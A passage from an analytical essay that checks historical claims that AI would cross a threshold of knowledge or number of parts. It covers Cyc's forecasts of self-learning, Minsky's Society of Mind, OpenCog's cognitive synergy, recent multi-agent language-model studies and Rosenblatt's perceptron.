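Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025) collects the project's figures from four decades of papers, talks and news reports. By Liu's account, within about five years the team stopped measuring progress by the encyclopedia and decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out instead of what they contain. In 1990 the team still reported that it was on schedule for 1995. Liu also quotes a 1991 magazine article predicting that Cyc would reach about 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995 and would then pick up knowledge more readily by reading than from its staff.

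In 1995 Lenat described the target differently, writing that he and Mary Shepherd had set out in 1984 to write a million axioms by hand as "a critical mass". Language understanding and machine learning would then add more, beginning in the mid-1990s. By his count, Cyc had about a million axioms covering 100,000 concepts after 100 person-years of work. He wrote that Cyc was moving towards the transition point and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

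The next forecast, which Lenat made in 2001, relied on volunteers. He expected people on the internet to enter 10 million assertions in the following year and to bring the total to 100 million by 2007. He predicted that by 2011 Cyc would have learned everything that people collectively know and would go on to do its own experiments. The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to 'computerize' common sense* (2002) summarises an April 2002 CNN report that gives the same figure of 100 million things in five years, about as many as a typical person knows.

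Reaching 100 million assertions by spring 2007 would have required Cyc to grow much faster than it had been growing. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik 2001) gave its size as 1.4 million assertions, and Stanford Magazine gave 1.5 million early the next year. From there, Cyc would have had to double about every ten months, but it had grown by only about 40 per cent in the six years to 2001.

Cycorp released a free public portion of Cyc, called OpenCyc, but withdrew it in 2017. In 2005 the company also launched an online game in which players judged whether statements were true. Liu found no figure for how much data the game collected. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach, who reported that Cyc had 5 million assertions after more than 25 years and that Lenat thought it would need 100 million to reason as a person does.

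In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, Lenat said that it had 95 per cent of what it needed to start learning for itself. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that he gave "the doneness of Cyc" as one reason for the launch of a new company to sell its services. He added that work remained, mostly in specialised fields such as finance and oncology. He was talking about a product as well as a research goal, so the remark alone is not a claim that Cyc had become generally intelligent. Together with the 95 per cent figure, though, it implies that about 16 million assertions should have been enough for Cyc to start learning for itself.

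| Forecast | Amount said to be enough | Expected result | Due | Size reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles and the common sense behind them | New articles need little new common sense | About 1995 | No count in articles | The team changed what it encoded |
| 1987 | Under a million frames | Better performance through generalisation and analogy | About 1994 | About 100,000 concepts in 1995 | Full amount not reached |
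| 1991 | 10 million facts | Reading overtakes hand entry | 1994 or 1995 | About 1 million assertions | Amount not reached |
| 1995 | 1 million axioms | Cyc learns by reading and discovery | From the mid-1990s | About 1 million in 1995 | Amount reached, hand entry continued |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions | As much knowledge as a typical person | 2007 | Probably under 5 million | Amount not reached |
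| 2015 | About 16 million assertions | Cyc learns for itself | Almost at once | Over 25 million by 2021 | Amount passed, hand-checking continued |

The forecasts of 1995 and 2015 test the idea of a threshold, because Cyc reached the amounts they named. In both cases people went on doing the work that the amount was supposed to make unnecessary, which counts against a threshold at those amounts, at least for a system of Cyc's design. The forecasts of 1987, 1991 and 2001 had the wrong dates, but they don't show what would happen at the amounts they named.

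### Did the required amount rise?

Cyc's target went from a million frames to ten million facts and then to a hundred million assertions, but the changing units make it less clear that the target kept receding as Cyc grew. A frame describes a whole concept, while an assertion is one statement. In 1995 Cyc had about ten axioms for each concept. At that rate, a million frames would hold about ten million assertions, so the 1987 target of a million frames was roughly the same size as the 1991 target of ten million facts.

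The 1995 figure was lower. Lenat recalled a plan for a million axioms, about a tenth of what a million frames would hold, and Cyc had just reached that number. In 2001 the figure rose to a hundred million, but for a different result, knowing as much as a typical person. In 2015 the figure for learning was about 16 million, again close to Cyc's size at the time.

The estimated size of the finished knowledge base rose most clearly between the 1985 plan and the 1987 estimate. The 1985 plan implies about 43,000 frames, if each article after the first 400 needed one frame for its subject and a tenth of a frame for new common sense. The 1987 estimate was 900,000 frames, or 30 per article, close to the 25 per article that the 1985 plan had allowed for the first 400. The later estimate therefore assumed that new articles would keep needing about as many frames as the early ones, without the saving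 that had made the first plan look feasible.

Lenat himself called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Writing a separate rule for each pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons, would take up to a million rules. Cyc instead had one general assertion that occupations rarely overlap, plus about a thousand for the exceptions, such as that surgeons are doctors. Both versions contain much the same knowledge, although one has a thousand times as many assertions.

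This is a good reason not to judge Cyc by its size, but it also undermines every forecast in the table. If a thousand assertions can replace a million, a threshold stated as a number of assertions has no fixed meaning. A better measure would have been the share of new knowledge that Cyc acquired without help, or its score on a fixed set of questions. The 1985 plan included measures of this kind, such as the number of new common-sense frames per article, but the later forecasts did not use them.

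### Size and cost

According to Liu, Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. His figures for the 1985 plan and for Cyc's size in 1995 agree with Lenat's papers. His figure for 2001, 1.5 million assertions, is close to the 1.4 million in Hiltzik's article.

Liu's estimates of the cost per assertion are less reliable. He calculates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. But Hiltzik reported that by 2001 the project had spent an estimated $50 million on 1.4 million assertions, or about $36 each. Liu's estimates also don't add up to his total of $200 million. If the first 15 million assertions had cost $5 each and the next 15 million $0.70 each, Cyc would have cost about $86 million.

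The low cost per assertion after 2015 may partly come from rounding. By 2017 the usual figures for the project were about 2,000 person-years and 24 million assertions. Later figures add six million assertions but still give 2,000 person-years, which makes the added assertions look almost free. But Liu writes that Cycorp always had at least 50 employees. Over five years they would add 250 person-years, which would cost $25 million at the $100,000 per person-year that he uses, or about $4 for each of the six million assertions.

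Even if the price did fall sevenfold, this need not mean that Cyc was helping itself to learn, because some assertions are far easier to write than others. Lenat estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes, including working out its content and testing it, which comes to $67 at $50 an hour. Between 2004 and 2008, Cycorp built a database of terrorist groups and attacks in which a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, for about $0.50 each. At those two prices, the average assertion costs $5 if about 7 per cent of new assertions are rules, and $0.70 if 0.3 per cent are. A shift from rules to simple facts could explain the whole fall, even if neither kind became cheaper.

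Cycorp did make such a shift, at least in part. After 2015 it concentrated on commercial customers, and much of what it added concerned their businesses. Formalising rules that a bank has already written down is easier than working out what everybody knows about fruit and vegetables. Staff also improve with practice, as in most industries. Liu mentions both explanations and thinks a sevenfold gain over 30 years is too small to show anything more.

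Liu finds that the number of assertions in Cyc grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every six years. A process that feeds itself can grow in this way, but if Cyc had crossed a threshold at about 16 million assertions, its growth should have sped up afterwards. It grew from 5 million assertions in about 2010 to 15 million in 2015, doubling every three or four years. The next doubling, to 30 million, took until about 2022. The dates are approximate, but they show Cyc growing more slowly after Lenat had declared it almost ready to learn, with no sign of a chain reaction.

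The most direct evidence comes from Lenat's last paper, which he wrote with the psychologist Gary Marcus in 2023. They wrote that language software and games had sped up entry, but a person still checked each axiom, including whether it was general enough and in the right context. A system that needs this check has not clearly reached the crossover, however quickly it suggests new axioms.

### Why Cyc did not begin to learn

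Lenat's usual explanation in the 2000s was that Cyc still knew too little. Cyc never came near 100 million assertions, so nobody can rule out that this many would have been enough. But if a lack of knowledge was holding Cyc back, its reading should have improved as it grew, and the few published results do not clearly show that it did. In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that Cyc could work out the grammar of about 75 per cent of sentences in a typical issue of USA Today, and could handle the meaning of most of those if it knew all the names. In 2006 a Cycorp team tested a system that turned English sentences into assertions. Human reviewers judged about half of the results correct, which is too few for such a system to add safely to its own knowledge without supervision. The two tests were different, so Cyc may have improved in ways they did not measure.

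Another possibility is that Cyc's knowledge was in the wrong form. Auerbach's example was the statement that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, and a cat with five is not impossible, so the rule needs exceptions, and specifying exceptions for every rule took more and more work. To limit this problem, Cyc used defaults, which are rules that stand until something contradicts them. But somebody still had to notice which contradictions mattered. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue remains a statue after it melts, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze but none that a statue has to keep its shape.

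The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected more broadly in Hiltzik's article that intelligence does not rest on a vast number of facts. He thought it consists of choosing among partly good options with imperfect knowledge. Liu suspects that much of what sentences convey cannot be expressed in Cyc's language. He searched the literature and found only four English sentences that Cycorp had published with their translations, all of them simple, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps." Four examples are too few to show what Cyc could not translate, but they are very few for a project whose next stage depended on reading.

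Cyc also had trouble finding and combining the facts in its knowledge base. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt tried it for two and a half hours, apparently in 1994 (Hiltzik's article gives 1984, when the project had just started). Cyc was good at finding inconsistencies between databases, but when Pratt asked common-sense questions such as "Can people run?", it seemed to get lost searching for the relevant facts. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he told Hiltzik. Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed the problem.

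Search is a serious obstacle for the theory that more knowledge leads to faster learning. If 10 rules could apply at each step of an argument, a five-step argument has 100,000 possible paths. If a larger knowledge base raises the number of applicable rules to 20, there are 3.2 million paths, or 32 times as many. Without a better way to choose among rules, adding knowledge can slow a system's use of the knowledge it already has.

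Cycorp responded by writing special inference programs for particular kinds of question. It had two in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 it switched off the most general one, because Cyc ran faster without it. The special programs made Cyc more useful, but each one meant more work for people. In unconfirmed accounts posted anonymously online, former employees described programmers who built the reasoning for an application by hand when Cyc could not produce it from general principles.

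Outsiders could not tell how much each of these problems mattered, because Cycorp published so little. Marcus told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that hardly anyone had said anything publicly about Cyc for a decade. The year before, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained that no systematic evaluation of it had been published. The secrecy removed one way to find out why Cyc failed to learn, though it does not explain the failure. If Cycorp had published results from the same test every few years, outsiders could have seen from the scores whether Cyc improved steadily as it grew, improved suddenly or stopped improving.

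The lack of openness also made the forecast about users less likely to come true. Outside researchers who studied a version of Cyc in 2010 found that even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right context for one piece of knowledge. That is a lot of time for anyone deciding whether to build on it. Cyc found paying customers, but it did not become the common foundation for other AI programs that the 1985 plan described.

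### The case for Cyc

Cycorp survived for decades without debt, longer than most pure research projects last. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* reported that about half of its revenue since 1996 had come from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for helping people search several databases at once. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of data to encode, followed by complicated questions about strategy. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored better than all the others combined.

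The best evidence that broad knowledge helped comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc turned doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches. Lenat said in 2019 that the staff had to add about 120,000 assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already there. If this is right, the earlier work saved a great deal of effort. This supports the Breadth Hypothesis more than it supports a threshold, because every general assertion that Cyc can reuse helps, whether or not the total has passed some amount. The figure also does not show how many of those assertions a simpler system would have needed.

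In 2023, Lenat and Marcus argued instead that AI needs explicit knowledge and reasoning before people can trust it. When Cyc answers a question, it can list the assertions and steps behind the answer, and a person can check each one. Language models, the neural networks trained on large amounts of text that power chatbots, were fluent but unreliable, so Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine them with Cyc. This role would be valuable but much smaller than the one in the 1987 plan, since a system can check other systems' answers without learning by itself.

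Stephen Wolfram, who built a large system for computing answers from curated data, also defended part of the original idea in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He agreed "wholeheartedly" that a useful AI must somehow have a lot of knowledge of the world built in. He treated how to encode that knowledge and how to use it as separate questions. One can accept his view of the goal and still think that millions of hand-written logical statements were a poor way to reach it.

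### What language models show

Language models acquired broad knowledge in a way that Lenat had considered hopeless. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its connections to make the correct piece more likely. It starts with no assertions, and nobody first enters a million facts about everyday life to help it understand what it reads.

Current language models routinely work out what "they" means in sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where it refers to the police, or to the demonstrators if "feared" becomes "advocated". Lenat argued in 1995 that statistics could not settle such cases, but the models learned to handle them from statistical patterns in text. This contradicts his claim that a system must have a large hand-built knowledge base before it can learn much from language.

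Language models also learned much of the "white space", the common sense that writers leave unstated. The Cyc team thought they had to enter this knowledge by hand because people seldom write it down, but unstated facts still affect what people write. Few texts mention that a person must be awake to eat, but in many stories people wake up before breakfast. Learning this connection helps a network predict such stories. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues wrote that the AI of the day could draw practically nothing from raw text. That was a fair description of the programs they knew, but they were wrong to conclude that the only remedy was to encode the knowledge by hand.

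One commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by the economist Robin Hanson, predicted that AI systems able to use Cyc should appear well before any that could read ordinary human writing, because Cyc's contents are more structured and easier to parse. But ordinary writing exists in enormous quantities, and its repetitions and variations gave neural networks far more to learn from than one carefully organised version of each fact.

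Liu uses machine translation to sharpen the conflict. Lenat held that good translation requires common sense, and that Cyc could turn its own logic into plain, if wooden, English fairly easily. If so, translating Japanese into English should take about as much understanding as translating Japanese into Cyc's logic. Neural networks translate Japanese into English without a hand-built knowledge base, so either they have acquired the necessary common sense or translation needs less of it than Lenat thought. The argument is not conclusive, because a translator can sometimes preserve an ambiguity that a logical version would have to resolve. But many ambiguities can't be preserved. Lenat's own example was that Japanese has separate words for hot and cold water, so someone translating into Japanese must know which one is in the kettle.

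The Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system's competence comes mainly from its knowledge, fits language models well. A language model trained on very little text is of little use, and the successful ones were trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Lenat was right that broad competence would require an enormous amount of human knowledge, but wrong about how a machine had to acquire it.

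Language models learn from text without a large hand-built knowledge base, so the amount of hand-built knowledge in Lenat's forecasts cannot be a general requirement for AI. Their success does not show what Cyc would have done with 100 million assertions. Whether language models have their own threshold depends on how their abilities change with size.

By 2023 Lenat had accepted that language models were often better than Cyc at understanding English. He and Marcus hoped the models would translate ordinary writing into Cyc's logic, so that Cyc could finally gain knowledge by reading. Cyc now had the hand-entered knowledge that was supposed to make reading possible, but it still needed language models, which had learned without such knowledge, to do the reading.

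## Systems built from many modules, from the Society of Mind to teams of language models

Lenat's forecasts for Cyc were about how much a system knows, but Minsky thought that how a mind is organised matters at least as much. In his theory a mind consists of many modules, but his book does not claim that intelligence appears once there are enough of them, as readers often assume. Some later projects came closer to claiming this, and since 2025 researchers have tested a related claim directly by varying the number of language models working on a task.

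### Builder and its agents

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) set out to explain how intelligence can come from unintelligent parts, which he called agents. His main example is a child stacking blocks. The agent Builder is in charge of towers, but all it does is switch on three other agents: Begin chooses a place, Add puts on a block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put, which depend on simpler agents such as See, Move and Grasp.

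Viewed from outside, Builder is what Minsky called an agency, a group that knows how to make towers. Inside it are only a few switches, none of which contains any knowledge of towers. A list of the agents is not enough to work out what the group can do, because that also depends on which agents control which.

Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had made a real Builder at MIT in the late 1960s, with a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer. The project took several years and hundreds of small programs. Much of the work went into things adults never notice, such as not taking a block out of the tower to put it on top. Afterwards Minsky wondered whether even a thousand such skills would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand.

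Minsky proposed the K-line as a mechanism for memory. When someone solves a problem, a K-line forms that connects to the agents active at the time. Switching it on later reactivates those agents and restores something like the state of mind that worked. Haase, who also studied AM, compared this to smearing your hands with red paint before mending a bicycle, so that the red marks later show which tools are good for mending bicycles. Unlike an assertion in Cyc, which states a fact about the world, a K-line records which agents to use.

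Papert's principle takes this further. The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that when someone pours water from a wide jar into a tall, thin one, young children think there is now more water, and older children do not. Minsky's explanation, which Daily Papert's *Papert’s Principle* reprints in part, is that the older child has gained two new managers, one for how the water looks and one for what has happened to it. Knowing that nobody added any water can now outweigh seeing how high it reaches. Minsky concluded that a mind cannot grow very much just by accumulating knowledge, and that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from "new administrative ways to use what one already knows".

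This is nearly the opposite of the argument for Cyc, and it fits Cyc's trouble finding facts it already had. Cycorp's special inference programs were new ways of using existing knowledge, but people had to write them.

### Did Minsky claim a threshold?

Minsky names no number of agents at which ability jumps. The closest he comes in *The Society of Mind* is a sentence on the first page, which says that joining agents in societies, "in certain very special ways", leads to true intelligence. This makes intelligence depend on how the agents are arranged. He does mention large numbers, such as the thousands or perhaps millions of small processes involved in everyday planning, but only to estimate how much machinery ordinary thought takes.

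Two of his comparisons do contain a jump. A box needs six boards to hold a mouse, and a straight flush in poker is worth something only as a complete hand. But Minsky used the box to show that containment isn't mysterious, since each board blocks one direction. A seventh board would add nothing. At most, the comparison suggests that some abilities need a complete set of parts, and a mind has many abilities. Without End, for example, Builder would still stack blocks but would not stop at the right time.

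Minsky also distrusted the kind of explanation that people now attribute to him. He thought words like "holistic" and "gestalt" served to "anesthetize a sense of ignorance" about how parts interact. In *The Society of Mind* he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not … any single, perfect principle". His student Push Singh, writing about the book in 2003, stressed that Minsky was not looking for one basic principle from which all thinking somehow emerges.

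Minsky saw size more as a difficulty than as a source of power. Builder can be active at the same time as Wrecker, an agent that knocks towers down, so something has to decide which one gets control. In an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky recalled that he and Papert expected the system to get "pretty big", so they needed "administrative theories" of how to keep one part from dominating the rest.

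The book therefore claims that intelligence needs many different parts and good management of them. It specifies no amount or date and predicts no self-feeding growth, unlike Minsky's 1966 article, which did mention a threshold. This makes the book a poor example of a failed threshold claim. Its claim is also hard to refute, because Minsky never listed all the agents or said how many would count as many.

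### What his students built

In *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (2004), Minsky, Singh and Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher with his own designs for layered minds, turned the idea into a research plan. They wrote that researchers should find ways to combine several methods of representing knowledge, drawing inferences and learning, rather than look for a single "unified theory" of intelligence.

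Singh's doctoral system, EM-ONE (2005), was the most direct attempt. It held a library of short stories about everyday events and a set of procedures called critics. Each critic recognised a type of problem and proposed a way to handle it. The critics were arranged in six layers, and the upper layers dealt with mistakes made in the lower ones. Singh tested the system in a simulated world where two robots tried to build a table that neither could easily assemble alone. He died the next year. His detailed demonstration covered only one scenario, so it shows that such a design can run, but not how ability changes as the number of critics grows.

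### Hundreds of expert systems

By then a much larger trial of combining modules had already gone badly. In the 1980s the obvious modules were expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that small packets of rules combined well within a single system, each making the others more useful. People hoped that hundreds of whole systems would combine in the same way, with even greater gains, but Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that this "dream fails to materialize".

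Their reason was that the "glue" between modules has to become larger and more sophisticated as each module's scope grows. They gave the example of a program that schedules machines in a factory. Its builders leave out everything the schedule doesn't need, including the fact that a milling machine has a solid metal base. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base, a person can see that the machine will still work for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. The program's description of the machine is too coarse to include the hole, and a second expert system about metalwork cannot add it, because the two systems have no common description of the machine.

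Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that the glue needed to join modules was common sense. That conclusion suited the project they were promoting, and they gave no figures for how attempts to join modules had gone. But their explanation does predict that joining modules should start to yield benefits if the modules share a language and a broad knowledge of the world.

They also doubted that having more parts would help in itself. A million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second, because each round of experiments depends on the results of the last. For most technical tasks, they thought nobody could yet design a community of more than about 100 independent parts.

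### OpenCog and cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, made the strongest claim of this kind. In 2008 he started OpenCog, an open-source project in which several methods work on one shared store of knowledge. One method draws uncertain inferences, another evolves small programs, and a third decides which items deserve attention. Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" to mean that each method helps the others when they get stuck. For example, the inference method soon faces too many possible steps, and the attention method can narrow them down.

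In 2011 Goertzel and his colleague Jared Wigmore added that this synergy is "tricky", in that a system with most of the right parts may show very little of what the complete system could do. This is a threshold claim, with the completeness of the design as the quantity.

The idea that a system of many modules has a threshold is at least coherent. Suppose a system needs ten parts to do a task and fails if any one of them fails. If each part works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the system succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. It succeeds about 60 per cent of the time if each part works 95 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent if each works 99 per cent of the time. If one part is missing, the system never succeeds, even if the other nine are perfect.

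Goertzel made his best-known forecast in a 2006 talk entitled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He was then working on Novamente, OpenCog's predecessor. Ten years later, OpenCog had controlled characters in virtual worlds and contributed to conversation software for robots, but it was nowhere near general intelligence. Goertzel and his colleagues later began a thorough redesign, called Hyperon. The date was wrong if one ignores the condition in the title, but his defenders can answer that nobody tried hard enough, and the project's funding was indeed small.

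Tricky synergy provides a second defence, which would be available even if the project had unlimited money. If a system performs badly, a part may be missing or badly tuned, and the theory predicts weak results until the design is complete. A hopeless design would produce the same results. For the scoring questions, this means nobody can establish whether the project reached its amount, because the only sign of a complete design is that it works.

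A claim like this becomes testable if its author lists the parts in advance, along with a separate measure of how well each should perform. Investigators could then predict the performance of the whole, as in the calculation above, and compare the prediction with the result. They could also remove one part from a working system, which should eliminate most of the system's ability if the strong version is right. Evidence from people gives that version only limited support, because those who lose the capacity to form new long-term memories can still converse and reason.

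### General intelligence as a network

Language models revived the idea of joining modules. An agent, in the newer sense, is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine and responding to the results. Unlike expert systems, these agents share a common language and have much of the common sense that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought was needed to join modules.

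In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that general intelligence might appear first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork hypothesis. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth write code to analyse trends, then combines the results.

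Their main argument is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so people will build many cheaper specialists and software to route work among them. The density of the network depends on how hard it is to connect an agent. If standard protocols make this nearly effortless, the network could quickly become much more complex. The change to general intelligence might be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks.

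The hypothesis specifies roughly which quantity matters and a mechanism, but not how much is needed or when the change would happen. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the change can be recognised when the network routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They do not define "wide enough" and accept that there may be no clear moment when the change happens.

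Progress in single agents has weakened one of their premises. They noted that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours about half the time. As single agents become more capable, there is less reason to expect the network to reach that point before they do.

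### Many voices in one model

Other researchers look for a society of agents inside a single model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It cites Minsky for the view that intelligence emerges from interacting agents, a reading that his book only partly supports.

In the study, two reasoning models and four ordinary ones worked on 8,262 problems, and another language model searched their written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. The reasoning models showed far more of these, even when the texts were equally long. All four ordinary models showed few, although the largest was more than 80 times the size of the smallest. The difference came with training for reasoning, and size alone did not produce it.

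To test whether the conversation helps, the team looked inside a smaller reasoning model and found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then had the model solve 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent when they strengthened the pattern and fell to 23.8 per cent when they suppressed it.

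They also trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model began to question and contradict itself, though it wasn't rewarded for this. After initial training on examples written as dialogues, it reached 38 per cent after 40 steps, compared with 28 per cent after initial training on monologues. The version without initial training eventually caught up, so for this model dialogue mainly made learning faster. In a second small model, the gap between the dialogue and monologue versions widened, to 40 against 18 per cent by step 150.

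The experiments are good evidence that argument-like reasoning helps, but weaker evidence for a society, because the "voices" are labels that another model applied to one network's text. When tested on transcripts of real debates, the labelling model assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. The surprise pattern also made the reasoning model check its answers more often, which explains part of the gain. The team did not vary the number of voices, so they could not have found a threshold. Changes of viewpoint became rarer after about step 160 of training, once the model could reach answers with fewer of them.

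### Adding agents

Majority voting shows why extra agents might help. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is then right 68 per cent of the time, rising to 73 per cent with nine agents. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right just 32 per cent of the time. Voting therefore has a real threshold, but it is in each agent's accuracy, at 50 per cent, not in the number of agents. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from voting.

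Tasks with many dependent steps are harder to divide among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models. In one kind, the members worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the other three, they debated, reported to a leader, or did both. The single agents and the teams all had the same instructions, tools and overall computing budget.

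| Task | Single agent's success | Worst team, relative change | Best team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. A single agent crafted a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team assigned one member to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third did necessary work. This agrees with what Lenat and Feigenbaum said about the cure for cancer.

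Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurts above that. This threshold comes from a statistical fit with a small benefit for the number of agents (0.040) and a penalty that grows with the single agent's score (0.236). The two cancel at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 in the units of the fit, which the researchers convert to 45 per cent. The benefit is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the penalty were known exactly, the crossing could lie anywhere between −0.31 and 0.66 in those units. Another reason for caution is that single agents in the table did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet the best team gained 81 per cent on one and 2 per cent on the other.

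*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the rule independently, using a plan published in advance and about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The team had one agent that talked to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the study's checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while producing 5.5 times as much text.

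The team had a design fault. Its planner did not receive the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of its orders to change a record. Yang and Shi reported the fault themselves and built a repair, but did not rerun the main experiment with it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that team than against teams in general. The fault also resembles the trouble with expert systems, since one part lacked information it needed about another, although both were copies of the same model.

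The other 2026 studies that Yang and Shi review mostly found that single agents do better than teams when both get the same amount of computation. One, by Li and colleagues, found that small models below a minimum level of ability fail to work together at all. As in voting, the threshold applies to the quality of the individual members.

The most direct evidence on the number of agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues, who built teams of one to nine agents from two Google models. With the weaker model, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined. With the stronger model, teams that debated peaked earlier, and teams with a leader gained less and less beyond five agents. The curves of performance against team size flatten or fall, whereas a critical mass would make them bend upwards.

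The likely cause is that larger teams need more coordination. The number of reasoning turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of team size in the researchers' formula, from about 7 for a single agent to a projected 157 for ten. On a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), each turn would shrink from about 670 tokens to about 30. A larger budget would let teams grow further before they hit this problem, and better ways for agents to exchange information might reduce it. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026 or a team of more than nine agents, so the much larger networks in the patchwork hypothesis remain untested.

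## Perceptrons and the early hope in larger neural networks

The parts of a neural network are much simpler than Minsky's agents, and nobody decides in advance what each part should do. The network learns the weights, or connection strengths, between them. Between 1958 and 1988, researchers argued about whether a network like this, when it could not yet do something, only needed more units. They used proofs as well as experiments, so parts of the argument have definite answers.

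### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted to know how a brain with largely random wiring could learn to recognise things. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a hypothetical machine with three kinds of unit:

- Sensory units form a retina. Each one fires when light falls on it.
- Association units each receive signals from a random selection of sensory units. Some of these signals push the association unit towards firing, and others hold it back.
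- Response units each combine the signals from many association units to give an answer, such as "square" or "circle".

Learning changes only the connections between association units and response units. In the simplest version of 1958, the experimenter forced the machine to give the right response, and the association units that were active at the time gained strength. By 1960 Rosenblatt had a better rule, which corrects errors. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives its steps:

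1. The trainer shows the machine a pattern, and some of the association units fire.
2. The response unit adds up the weights of its connections from those units, and fires if the total reaches its threshold.
3. If the answer is right, the weights stay as they are.
4. If the response unit should have fired but did not, each active connection gains a fixed amount. If it fired when it should not have, each active connection loses that amount.

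Suppose a response unit has two inputs and a threshold of 1.5, and should fire only when both inputs are on. Its weights start at 0. The first time both inputs are on, the total is 0 and the unit wrongly fails to fire, so the learning rule adds 1 to each weight. The total is now 2 with both inputs on, 1 with only one on, and 0 with neither, so the unit responds correctly in all four cases after one correction.

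Rosenblatt proved that this rule always succeeds after a finite number of corrections, as long as some setting of the weights can do the task. Minsky did not believe this at first, and later said he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

In the 1958 paper, Rosenblatt also analysed how a perceptron's size affects its accuracy. When patterns fall into distinct classes, such as squares and circles, accuracy rises with practice to a ceiling, which is the same for new patterns as for familiar ones. Adding association units brings the ceiling as close to 100 per cent as one likes, and Rosenblatt thought that several thousand would make errors negligible for squares and circles. The improvement is steady, with diminishing returns and no jump. For example, if a pattern activates each association unit with a probability of 7 per cent, the chance that at least one unit in a group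 responds is 52 per cent for a group of 10 and 99.9 per cent for a group of 100, so more units then add almost nothing to this part of his formula.

Rosenblatt also described cases in which size would not help. If both the patterns and their labels were random, a perceptron could memorise some of them, but it would never do better than chance on new ones. Even with distinct classes, it could generalise only if two members of the same class activated the same association units more often than chance, and members of different classes less often. A perceptron could learn to name an object on the left of its retina, but "name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult, because it required recognising a relationship. Rosenblatt wrote that some system "more advanced in principle" seemed to be necessary for that.

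### The publicity of July 1958

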